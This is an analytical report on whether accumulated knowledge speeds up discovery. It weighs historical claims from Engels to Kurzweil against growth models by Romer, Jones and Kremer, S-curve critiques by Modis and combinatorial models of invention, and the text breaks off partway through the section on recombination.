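# Does Accumulated Knowledge Always Yield More Knowledge?

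## What the claim says and where it came from

Werner von Siemens, Leo Daft, Charles Van Depoele and Frank Sprague each have a claim to inventing the electric streetcar between 1881 and 1888. All four started from the railway, the electric motor, the generator, and the theory of electromagnetism behind the last two. Nobody could have built an electric streetcar in 1780, because most of these parts did not exist. That four people invented one within eight years suggests that it was a fairly short step once the parts existed.

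Economists, sociologists and forecasters have generalized from cases like this to the claim that a larger stock of knowledge reliably produces more new knowledge. This report calls that claim the premise. Many arguments that progress in science and technology will keep speeding up depend on it, and people often treat it as too obvious to need support. But the premise can be read as claims of very different strength, and the streetcar example supports only the weakest.

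### Knowledge, stocks and flows

One patient's lipid reading from a blood test is a piece of data. Ten thousand readings matched with records of who later had a heart attack are information, because they bear on a question. Knowledge is what someone can learn from those records and rely on, for example that lowering a certain lipid lowers the risk of a heart attack. An idea is a proposal, such as a new drug to lower that lipid, and it may turn out to be wrong.

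These can grow at different speeds. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of forecasts of runaway progress, gives a medical example. Devices that run many tests on a single drop of blood may supply huge amounts of data, he writes, but doctors already have more physiological information than they can use, and more of it will do little good until biology and pathology advance too. Most figures for the growth of knowledge are counts of something easier to count, like papers or patents.

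The stock of knowledge is everything known and usable at a given time. The flow is what people add to it in a year. A stock can rise every year while the flow stays flat, just as a saver who puts away the same sum each month gets richer without saving any faster. The premise is that a larger stock increases the flow.

Suppose 100 researchers have 1,000 results to draw on and add 50 a year. Later there are 2,000 results and still 100 researchers. The weak reading of the premise is that people make new knowledge out of old knowledge. That can be true however many results the researchers now add each year, even if they add only 30 because the easy problems are gone. The middle reading is that a larger stock of results speeds discovery for the same effort, so the researchers must now add more than 50 a year, perhaps 60. The strong reading is that the speed of discovery rises at least in proportion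 to the stock, so they must now add at least 100 a year.

The streetcar and the footnotes in scientific papers are evidence for the weak reading, because they show that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries. The middle and strong readings are about how the rate of discovery changes when the stock of knowledge doubles, which neither example measures.

In one real field, the weak reading seems to hold and the middle reading to fail, at least if papers are a fair measure of results. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, counted papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951). From 1760 to 1880 the running total doubled every 11.8 years. After about 1880 it grew almost linearly until his data ended in 1949, though he had no figures for the 1920s and filled them in. Mathematicians kept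 using old results the whole time, but they added papers at roughly the rate of 1880. Price offered two explanations. The field may have moved from exploring unknown territory to consolidating what was familiar, or it may have stopped attracting new workers. On the second explanation, a constant number of mathematicians wrote papers at a constant rate, even though they had an ever larger literature to draw on.

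### Four kinds of growth

The readings matter because they lead to different curves. Here are four, each starting from a stock of 1:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each period) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential (double each period) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Hyperbolic (doubling time keeps halving) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
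| S-shaped (ceiling of 16) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 13.0 |

In linear growth, the yearly addition does not depend on the existing stock. In exponential growth, the addition is proportional to the stock, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with the stock, so each doubling is faster than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes three periods, the second takes one and a half, and the third takes three quarters, so infinitely many doublings fit into six periods. People almost always read this infinity as a sign that the formula must stop applying before then. S-shaped, or logistic, growth begins like exponential growth and then flattens toward a ceiling. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives one reason why knowledge might follow this pattern: if there are only finitely many useful facts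 about nature, each new one gets harder to find as fewer remain.

With research effort held constant, the strong reading implies that the stock of knowledge grows exponentially if discovery speeds up exactly in proportion to the stock, and hyperbolically if discovery speeds up more than that. The middle reading by itself guarantees only that the number of discoveries per year goes up, and the stock's percentage growth may still fall year after year. Someone who says that progress is "accelerating" could mean either reading.

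The early part of a curve is also a poor guide to whether growth is exponential or S-shaped. If the ceiling in the table were 16,000 instead of 16, the S-shaped row would reach 63.7 in period 6, compared with 64 for the exponential row.

### From Engels to Ogburn

Friedrich Engels put forward the strong reading in 1844, in an essay against the political economists of his day. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food production grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so that people always press on the food supply. Engels answered that Malthus had left out science. He wrote that population grows in proportion to the size of the last generation, and science grows "in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation", so it too advances geometrically. In the same passage, Engels demanded proof that the yield of land rises arithmetically,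 but he did not prove his own ratio for science. He cited how much farming owed to two chemists, Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig, which is good evidence that science had helped farmers but does not show that science grows geometrically.

Sixty years later the American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. By his rough reckoning, the power people got from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. For ocean steamers he started with 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halved it for each earlier decade, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835, a figure he thought accurate enough. He had no statistics for the time before 1820, where he wrote that "theory may assume what it likes". For the longer run he chose a rule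 of squares, in which the force of one century is the square of the force of the century before. Starting from 2, this gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, much faster than exponential growth. Adams granted that any other formula would do as well and said he picked this one for its simplicity. He predicted that if the rate of progress since 1800 held, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

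Adams measured energy use. Coal output depends on what engineers know, but also on mines, markets and the number of people who want heat, and he did not try to separate these factors.

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, was more careful. In *Social Change* (1922) he proposed that the number of inventions depends on the size of the "material culture", meaning the tools, materials and techniques a society already has. He pointed out that people at the end of the last ice age could not have invented the streetcar, but that many inventions followed once societies had steam power and the machinery to go with it. His reason, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarizes it, was that the number of possible new combinations rises as the material culture grows. He also said that people of a given mental ability may find it easier to invent when the material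 culture is larger, which is almost exactly the middle reading.

Ogburn gave the base so much of the credit because skeletons suggested that human bodies, including brains, had changed little in 25,000 years, while culture had changed enormously. He concluded that something other than better brains must explain why cultural change had sped up. He doubted that modern Europeans, sent back to the ice age without their tools and learning, would develop any faster than people did the first time. This argument rules out better brains but not population growth, since there were also far more people by 1900 than in the ice age. Ogburn recognized this and listed population among the other influences on invention, along with contact between cultures and how hostile a society is to new things.

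He compared this process to compound interest and spent several pages on where the comparison fails. Societies lose some of what they know, and some inventions lead to more new ones than others do. Steam power led to many, far more than the turbine did. He therefore expected growth to come in jumps separated by quiet periods, which no constant rate of interest could describe. His evidence was American patent counts back to about 1840, which he called valuable but fragmentary. He added "if it be a fact" after stating that a larger stock brings more inventions, a qualification that later users of the idea have mostly dropped.

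Gerhard Lenski, a later American sociologist, also thought that innovation depends on more than accumulated knowledge. In his account, a society's store of cultural information is one of seven things that affect its rate of innovation. The others include population size, contact with other societies, the physical environment and attitudes toward change. A society with a large store of information might still invent very little if its priests were hostile to change.

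### Price's curves

The best-known numbers for the premise come from Price, who found that scientific literature and manpower had doubled every 10 to 15 years for nearly three centuries, with some anomalies. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he attributed this growth to "the ability of old science to breed new". He reasoned that the average paper receives one citation a year and a new paper needs to cite about 12 others, so every 12 existing papers yield one new paper a year and the literature grows by about 8 percent annually.

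The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain the growth. If each new paper cites 12 earlier ones and each existing paper is cited once a year, the literature must grow by one twelfth a year, whatever the cause. Price himself had suggested a simpler cause in 1951, when he wrote that the amount published in a year is probably proportional to the number of people doing research. If so, the exponential growth in papers mainly reflects growth in the number of researchers, and it can't show that a larger stock of knowledge makes each researcher more productive.

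A famous statistic has the same weakness. Price says in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the enlarged edition of his 1963 book, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. Any steady doubling gives a figure like that. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and they live for 45 years after starting work, then at any date, whether in 1800 or today, seven eighths of all the scientists who have lived so far are alive. Gastfriend concludes in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* that if science is growing exponentially, the upheavals of the past 200 years are "only the tip of the iceberg". That conclusion assumes that each scientist will keep finding about as much as before.

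The growth rate also depends on what is counted. A reviewer of the 1963 book in The New York Review of Books reported that science doubles every ten or fifteen years by most measures, but every twenty if one counts only very good work. In 1965 Price, who had done the most to establish the exponential curve, conjectured that the logarithm of the number of papers is a better measure of a field's real size. The logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the step from 1,000 papers to 2,000 is as big as the step from 100,000 to 200,000. On that measure, three centuries of exponential growth in papers would be linear growth in science, with no acceleration.

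He also expected this growth to end. Two more tenfold increases, he wrote in a line quoted by Today in Science History, would leave "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". In 1965 he thought the leading countries had begun to fall behind the old trend around 1950 and would reach the end of free growth within 30 to 45 years, while developing countries might keep the world total on its usual course.

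Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, call the forecast of a plateau strikingly false, noting that mainstream journals in science, technology and medicine now publish about 3.5 million papers a year. The physicist David Goodstein (1994) had taken nearly the opposite view in *The Big Crunch*, writing that the long era of exponential expansion "ended decades ago" and that scientific institutions had yet to accept it. They disagree partly because Goodstein had in mind funding, posts and careers after the boom of 1950 to 1970, while Baker and colleagues count papers worldwide, where Price had left room for growth to continue. Their explanation for the growth is more useful for assessing the premise than the count itself. They credit the spread of universities and mass education, which brought far more people into research in far more countries. Growth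 through added effort fits the middle reading, but it fits equally well a world in which the stock of knowledge doesn't make researchers any faster.

### Kurzweil's law and Fuller's doublings

The best-known modern version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who announced a "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. As Sandberg describes it, the law starts from feedback. An evolutionary process uses the better methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. Kurzweil counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes. A second feedback is that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself. Any particular approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches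 its limits, but a new one then takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil also gave equations for the growth of computing power. He expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Only the first feedback is the premise. The second is about money and people, and could produce acceleration even if old knowledge gave no help. The argument depends heavily on the clause about new approaches, because without it each technology follows an S-shaped curve and stops. The evidence for that clause is that replacements have come along in the past. The standard objection, recorded on the discussion site LessWrong, is that an exponential curve that fits the data so far is no evidence by itself, since other curves fit too and most of them slow down drastically.

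Nordmann denies that technological progress has accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer arrive, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill in his own. He adds that the steep rise in productivity since 1750 owes much to new markets and the division of labor, which are not technology. The productivity argument is stronger, because a list of inventions depends heavily on who draws it up, and his dates from 2008.

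Buckminster Fuller, the American architect and futurist, supplied the figures that people repeat most often. In *Critical Path* (1981), he took all human knowledge in the year 1 as one unit. He estimated that it had doubled by about 1500, again by 1750, and again by 1900, so the doublings took about 1,500, 250 and 150 years.

These figures are an impression of history, and it is hard to find anything they measure. Fuller's unit is "everything known in the year 1", and there is no way to count how many such units people knew in 1750. A comparison with Price shows how loose the estimate is. At one doubling every 15 years, the slow end of Price's range, scientific literature grew about a thousandfold between 1750 and 1900, while Fuller has knowledge only doubling over the same period. Either could be defensible for some meaning of "knowledge", but they can't both be measurements of the same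 quantity. Fuller's intervals also don't follow a simple law such as hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before. They shrink by a factor of six and then by less than two.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for ever-faster progress runs like this:

1. People make new knowledge out of existing knowledge. (This is the weak reading.)
2. New knowledge joins the stock, and people lose or discard little of it, so the stock grows.
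3. A larger stock lets the same research effort produce more discoveries per year. (The premise enters here, in its middle reading.)
4. The gain is at least proportional to the stock, even after allowing for harder problems and longer training. (This is the strong reading.)
5. Research effort does not fall.
6. Steps 3 and 4 go on holding for stocks much larger than any so far.
7. Therefore discovery keeps speeding up, exponentially if step 4 only just holds and faster if it holds with room to spare.

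Most of the historical evidence supports steps 1 and 2. Engels asserted step 4, Ogburn argued for step 3 with reservations, and Kurzweil tried to support step 6 by arguing that new approaches replace old ones. Arguments for an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement in AI once AI systems start improving AI, change step 5 by having machines supply the effort.

Progress could speed up even if steps 3 and 4 were both false. If the number of researchers doubles every 15 years and each one finds as much as before, discoveries also double every 15 years, and a chart of them looks just like the one the premise would produce. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much effort went into the research.

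## How strongly knowledge must help discovery for progress to accelerate

Economists separate the contribution of effort from that of accumulated knowledge with one equation:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, R is research effort (the people working on discovery, or their equivalent in machines and money), and dA/dt is the yearly flow of new knowledge. The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they find only 41 percent more, because some repeat each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) is knowledge feedback: when the stock doubles and effort stays the same, the flow changes by a factor of 2^φ. The premise is a claim about the size of φ.

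Take the 100 researchers whose stock grew from 1,000 results to 2,000. If their output rose from 50 new results a year to 60, φ is about 0.26. If it rose to 100, φ is 1, and if it fell to 30, φ is about −0.74. The weak reading fits all three cases, since it requires only that new knowledge keeps appearing. The middle reading requires φ above 0, and the strong reading requires φ of at least 1.

In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) compares a positive φ to researchers standing on the shoulders of earlier ones, and a negative φ to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Both effects can occur in the same field at once, and φ is the net result.

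Dividing both sides of the equation by A turns it into an equation for percentage growth, a form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, also uses:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

The difficulty parameter β (beta) is positive whenever φ is below 1, and then each further 1 percent improvement takes more effort than the last. So if φ lies between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps researchers add more with the same effort, even though ideas are getting harder to find when progress is measured in percentages.

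### A century of constant effort

Suppose a fixed group of researchers starts with a stock of knowledge of 1, initially growing at 2 percent a year. The table shows how the stock changes over the next century for five values of φ.

| φ | Stock after 100 years | Yearly addition by then (0.02 at the start) | Percentage growth by then | Years for first doubling | Years for second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
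| −2 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.3% | 117 | 933 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.7% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.04 | 1% | 41 | 59 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.15 | 2% | 35 | 35 |
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 29 | 21 |

At φ = 0.5, knowledge helps discovery, and the same number of researchers adds twice as much knowledge per year at the end of the century as at the beginning. But the stock of knowledge has quadrupled in the meantime, so its percentage growth has halved, from 2 percent to 1 percent, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If income follows the stock of knowledge, economic growth would slow for as long as the number of researchers stayed fixed.

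In the bottom row, growth accelerates. After 50 years the stock is 4 and growing at 4 percent a year. After 90 years it is 100 and growing at 20 percent, and after 99 years it is 10,000 and growing at 200 percent. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the stock reaches infinity depends on how far φ is above 1. Starting from the same 2 percent growth rate, the stock reaches infinity in 50 years if φ = 2, 500 years if φ = 1.1, and 5,000 years if φ = 1.01.

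In theory, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero if φ is below 1 and rises without limit if φ is above 1, but values close to 1 are hard to distinguish in practice. After a century, the stock of knowledge is 7.2 at φ = 0.99 and 7.5 at φ = 1.01, a difference too small to detect in historical records. A forecast of runaway progress within decades therefore requires φ well above 1 or a growing supply of effort.

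The value of φ also depends on how people measure the stock. Suppose one economist counts designs, another measures the productivity they make possible, and productivity rises with the square of the number of designs. If the first finds φ = 0, the second will find φ = 0.5 for the same history. They would disagree about the middle reading but not about the strong one, because squaring the measure halves the distance between φ and 1 without changing which side of 1 it is on. Taking logarithms has a larger effect. If φ = 1 for the number of papers in a field, it falls to 0 for the logarithm of that number, which Price suggested is the better measure of the field.

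### Kurzweil's two straight lines

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, derives exponential growth in computing from two assumptions. He writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C1 × W

The second is that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so the yearly addition to W is a constant, C2, times V. Substituting C1 × W for V makes the yearly addition C1 × C2 × W, which is proportional to the existing stock of knowledge. This is the case of φ = 1 with constant effort, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil has assumed the mildest form of the strong reading by making both relationships linear.

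W doesn't appear directly in the second assumption. Old knowledge helps only by producing better computers, which then discover a fixed amount of new knowledge per calculation. His reason is that more powerful computers let engineers design the next generation more quickly. This is a good reason to expect some help, but it doesn't show that each calculation yields as much new knowledge as it used to. If each doubling of knowledge increased the calculation needed for the next piece of knowledge by 41 percent, the overall exponent would fall to 0.5, and computing power would follow the middle row of the table instead of growing exponentially.

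Kurzweil considers his first assumption conservative. He argues that improvements in circuits, wiring and processor design each multiply a computer's speed, so computing power should rise faster than linearly with knowledge. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, shows that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if each unit of it multiplies the rate of discovery by the same factor, or if that rate is proportional to existing knowledge raised to any power above 1. Kurzweil doubts both results because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting an exponent above 1 in the long run, but not for choosing exactly 1 over, say, 0.7.

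In his own data, computing speed per dollar also grew faster than his first model allows. Across 49 calculators and computers from throughout the 20th century, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. With φ = 1 and constant effort, the doubling time should never change. He therefore added N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. The yearly addition to knowledge is then proportional to N × W, and the percentage growth rate is proportional to N. If spending doubles every ten years, so does the growth rate.

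This is the "double exponential" growth the essay is known for. (The final formula in the 2001 version has a growth rate that rises only linearly, and the 2005 appendix gives the correct formula.) The extra acceleration comes from the spending. Kurzweil expects people to spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, which is plausible, but the derivation simply assumes that budgets grow exponentially.

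In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives the same curve without assuming that spending grows. He adds a bonus for connections between pieces of knowledge, which makes the rate of discovery rise slightly more than in proportion to the stock of knowledge. He takes the size of the bonus from an estimate of a communications network's value, in which each user's benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of users. He doesn't show that knowledge behaves this way. His main evidence is that the resulting curve fits the computer data, but the spending model also fits them.

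### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Paul Romer had used the same exponent in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He measured the stock of knowledge by the number of designs for new goods, and research effort by human capital, meaning researchers' education and training. In his model, the number of new designs per year equals a constant times the human capital in research times the number of existing designs. Kurzweil's second model has the same form, with spending in place of human capital.

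Romer included existing designs because knowledge is nonrival, so one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Thomas Jefferson made the point in an 1813 letter that Jones quotes: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me." A patent on a widget stops other firms from selling widgets, but their engineers can still read the patent and learn something that helps them design a different product. Romer also argued that an engineer working today is more productive than one with the same amount of schooling a hundred years earlier, because engineers have solved a century of design problems in between.

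These arguments support φ above 0, but they don't show that φ is 1. Romer wrote that unbounded growth in his model is "more like an assumption than a result", and that he chose the straight-line form largely because it made the mathematics easier. If existing knowledge helped research less as the stock grew, he explained, skilled people would gradually move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He thought only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were running out, and he saw none in recent history that they were. He wanted to find out how other conditions affect the growth of knowledge, so the far future mattered little for his purpose. He also left out obsolescence, since no new good in his model is ever a close substitute for an old one.

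If φ is 1, the percentage growth rate is proportional to research effort. An economy that grows at 2 percent and doubles its researchers should grow at 4 percent from then on. Jones (1995) found that this prediction fails for industrialized countries, where the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth rates showed no upward trend.

In a second paper that year, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit this evidence. Letting φ fall below 1 changes what drives growth in the long run. In the percentage form of the equation, R^λ / A^β, growth can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. If research effort grows at n percent a year, the top grows at λ × n percent and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

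long-run growth rate of A = λ × n / β

If the number of researchers grows at 1 percent a year and λ is 1, knowledge eventually grows at 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5, at 1 percent when φ is 0, and at a third of a percent when φ is −2. Growth is exponential in all three cases. Because knowledge can grow exponentially even when each discovery is harder than the last, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing, steady exponential growth is poor evidence that φ = 1.

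Doubling the number of researchers once, then letting it grow at its old rate, also has different effects in Jones's model and Romer's. In Jones's model with φ = 0.5, the growth rate of knowledge doubles at first and then gradually returns to its old level, by which time the stock of knowledge is four times as large as it would otherwise have been. In Romer's model, where φ = 1, the growth rate stays higher permanently.

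Jones's result makes the source of growing research effort important. He calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest comes from longer schooling, a better match between talents and jobs, and a rising share of people doing research around the world. That share can rise for a long time, but not beyond 100 percent. Longer schooling has a similar limit, because 20 years of education improves each researcher by a fixed amount rather than making every generation better than the last.

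Education could replace population growth as a source of progress only if people learned faster in proportion to what earlier generations knew. Jones finds essentially no evidence that students whose parents have twice as much human capital learn twice as much per hour. Population is different, in his view, because people reproduce roughly in proportion to their number. That makes exponential growth in population natural in a way that exponential growth in knowledge from constant effort is not, though people may not keep choosing to have enough children to sustain it.

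Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* offers another possible explanation for the flat growth rates. A bigger market attracts more research, but the extra researchers may work on a wider variety of products that solve similar problems. Effort per product then stays the same, and so does the rate at which each product improves. In that case, φ could be 1 within every product line even though extra researchers don't raise the overall growth rate. Deciding between Young's explanation and Jones's requires data on research into particular products as well as national totals. Using only the totals, Jones later estimated φ at about −2 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1.

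### More people, more ideas

In 1682 the English economist William Petty remarked that one is more likely to find an ingenious and curious man among 4 million people than among 400. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this idea to explain why human progress sped up over most of history, and his explanation does not require a large φ.

Kremer assumes that land is fixed and that population grows until income per person falls back to a basic level. An improvement in farming therefore eventually supports more people instead of making each person richer. If land accounts for a third of output, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size. A larger population then produces more ideas, which allow the population to grow further.

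Suppose φ is 0, so old knowledge does not help inventors, and suppose the population rises eightfold whenever technology doubles. Eight times as many people then have eight times as many ideas a year, while the stock of ideas has only doubled, so technology's percentage growth rate is four times as high. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, which would require φ above 1 if effort were constant.

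With these numbers and λ at 1, percentage growth rises even if φ is strongly negative, as long as it is above −2. At −2, doubling technology cuts each person's output of ideas to a quarter, but there are eight times as many people. The flow of new ideas therefore doubles along with the stock of technology, and percentage growth stays constant.

Kremer tested the idea against estimates of world population going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 percent from then until the year 1, by about 0.07 percent from the year 1 to 1600, and by about 2 percent by the 1960s. The growth rate was roughly proportional to population, as his simplest model predicts. The early figures are archaeologists' guesses, but growth rates before farming were surely tiny. He found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates.

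He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. The regions presumably started with similar technology, but larger ones had room for more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order.

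Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in their soils, crops and animals as well as in population. The comparison is still useful because the regions began with roughly equal stocks of knowledge, so differences in population can explain why they diverged, while their initial stocks can't. A positive φ could then have widened the gap, but the comparison can't show by how much.

The population record alone can't determine the value of φ either. Kremer points out that history up to recent times would look much the same if population had no effect on discovery and φ were about 4, so that accumulated knowledge alone drove progress. He rejects this possibility because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With φ at 4, its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which did not happen.

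Kremer argues more generally that φ can't be above 1. If it were, growth rates would rise by larger and larger steps. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 percent a year to 2 percent over the 19th century, so it should have risen by more than another 1.5 points over the 20th, to above 3.5 percent, but it didn't. Kremer concedes that φ might have been high for most of history and then dropped, but he finds this unlikely because systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another.

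Kremer combines the long record with Jones's formula for modern growth and calculates that φ is 2/5 and the exponent on population is 6/5. That would make the middle reading true and the strong reading false. But he used population growth of 1 percent a year to stand for growth in research effort, and the number of researchers has grown much faster. If more effort went into the same growth, existing knowledge must have helped less, and φ must be lower than 2/5. This is one reason his figure is so far above Jones's −2.

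The acceleration that Kremer explains has already ended, at least for population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the earlier trend and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. But the percentage growth of population has been falling since the 1960s. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so new technology no longer led to more people. Acceleration could resume if better technology produced more researchers in another way, for example by building machines that do research.

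### S-curves and what replaces them

Jones and Kremer mostly treat φ as a fixed number. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the strength of growth must change as a process matures. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues against Kurzweil that every exponential trend in nature turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. On an S-curve, growth is proportional both to how much has already happened and to how much remains before the ceiling.

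For a technology with constant effort behind it, φ therefore falls as the technology approaches its ceiling. It is close to 1 at the start, when the ceiling is far off, 0 at halfway, and −2 at three quarters. Measuring φ early would give good support for the strong reading, while measuring it late would suggest that accumulated knowledge hinders discovery.

Modis tries to estimate how much growth is left when an exponential trend starts to look dramatic. When an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, it is visibly below the matching exponential, by 15 percent, and has only a sevenfold increase left. He placed the dramatic moment at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling for US oil production, transistors on computer chips and world population. That would leave room for at most a 14-fold increase, far too little for the changes Kurzweil expects.

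The estimate is weaker than it looks because it depends on both the moment and the ceiling he chooses. He expected chips to gain less than another factor of eight, and pointed to Poulson, an Intel processor due in 2012, as a sign that growth was slowing. Poulson had about 3 billion transistors, while Apple's M3 Max, from 2023, has 92 billion.

Kurzweil had answered the general objection in 2001 by claiming that new technologies replace saturated ones. He wrote that computing had gone through this at least four times, moving from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit but put it beyond the 21st century.

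Kurzweil (2006) later wrote, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, that anyone extending an exponential trend must make sure that the technologies needed to continue it are available and won't reach limits of their own. So the case for continued growth depends on what engineers know about the next technology, and a smooth past curve isn't enough. Kurzweil also wrote that by a singularity he means a change so profound that it is difficult, though not impossible, to see past it, and not a point of infinite growth.

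Modis replies that a chain of S-curves can itself be part of a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries. After each of the first three, an observer could have said that new methods always come along, and would have been right until no stable elements were left to find. Italy's railways spread in three waves and then stopped. These examples show that replacement can end, but not that it is about to end in computing, where nobody has a list of possible machines comparable to the periodic table.

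The two men also read the same historical data differently. A chart near the start of Kurzweil's 2005 book uses milestones that Modis had collected, from the Big Bang to the internet, which come closer together over time. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them, and both fitted well. The exponential predicted the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022, while the S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. Modis acknowledges that the data are weak. One of his source timelines consisted of his own guesses, and he suggests that the milestones may crowd together only because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

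Kurzweil's forecast for computing is easier to check. He used a double exponential to predict that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations a second. Its low-precision modes for neural networks are much faster, but they still provide less than a tenth of the calculations per dollar that he predicted. Computing improved enormously, as Kurzweil expected, but more slowly than he forecast.

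Kurzweil's answer to Modis also requires each new technology to add enough computing power. If one arrives every decade and each adds the same amount, the total grows in a straight line. Exponential growth requires each to multiply the total by the same factor, and double exponential growth requires the multiplications to come faster and faster. In Kurzweil's data, they did come faster and faster over the five computing technologies of the 20th century. But people were also spending far more on computing by the end of the century than at the start, and in his own main model the doublings speed up because of that spending.

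## Making new ideas by combining old ones

The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers but doesn't explain why. The usual explanation is recombination, making new ideas by combining existing ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Ogburn had the same process in mind when he argued that a larger material culture makes more inventions possible.

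Recombination seems to support the strong reading because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients. Three ingredients, A, B and C, give four combinations of two or more: AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so N ingredients give 2^N subsets, including the empty one and the N single ingredients. Each added ingredient doubles the count. Ten ingredients give 1,024 subsets, twenty give about a million, and 266 give about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

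If people discovered a fixed share of the possible combinations each year, φ would be well above 1. If only pairs count, doubling the stock from 100 ideas to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, about fourfold, so φ is about 2. If combinations can be any size, φ keeps rising as the stock grows.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for whatever could come next, given what exists now. The electric streetcar was in the adjacent possible in 1880 but not in 1780. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study a formula for how the number of existing things grows when people, or nature, keep combining them:

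M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + the sum, for i from 2 to M(t), of α(i) × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of objects, such as inventions, songs or species, at step t. The extinction rate μ is the share of them that disappears at each step, so the first term counts the survivors. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M(t), and α(i) is the fraction of those choices that produce something new. The sum adds the successful pairs, triples and so on, up to a combination of everything that exists.

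In the simplest case, every combination works and nothing disappears, so the formula reduces to M(t+1) = 2^M(t) − 1. Two objects then become 3, 7, 127 and about 10^38 in successive steps, and the number after that has about 10^38 digits.

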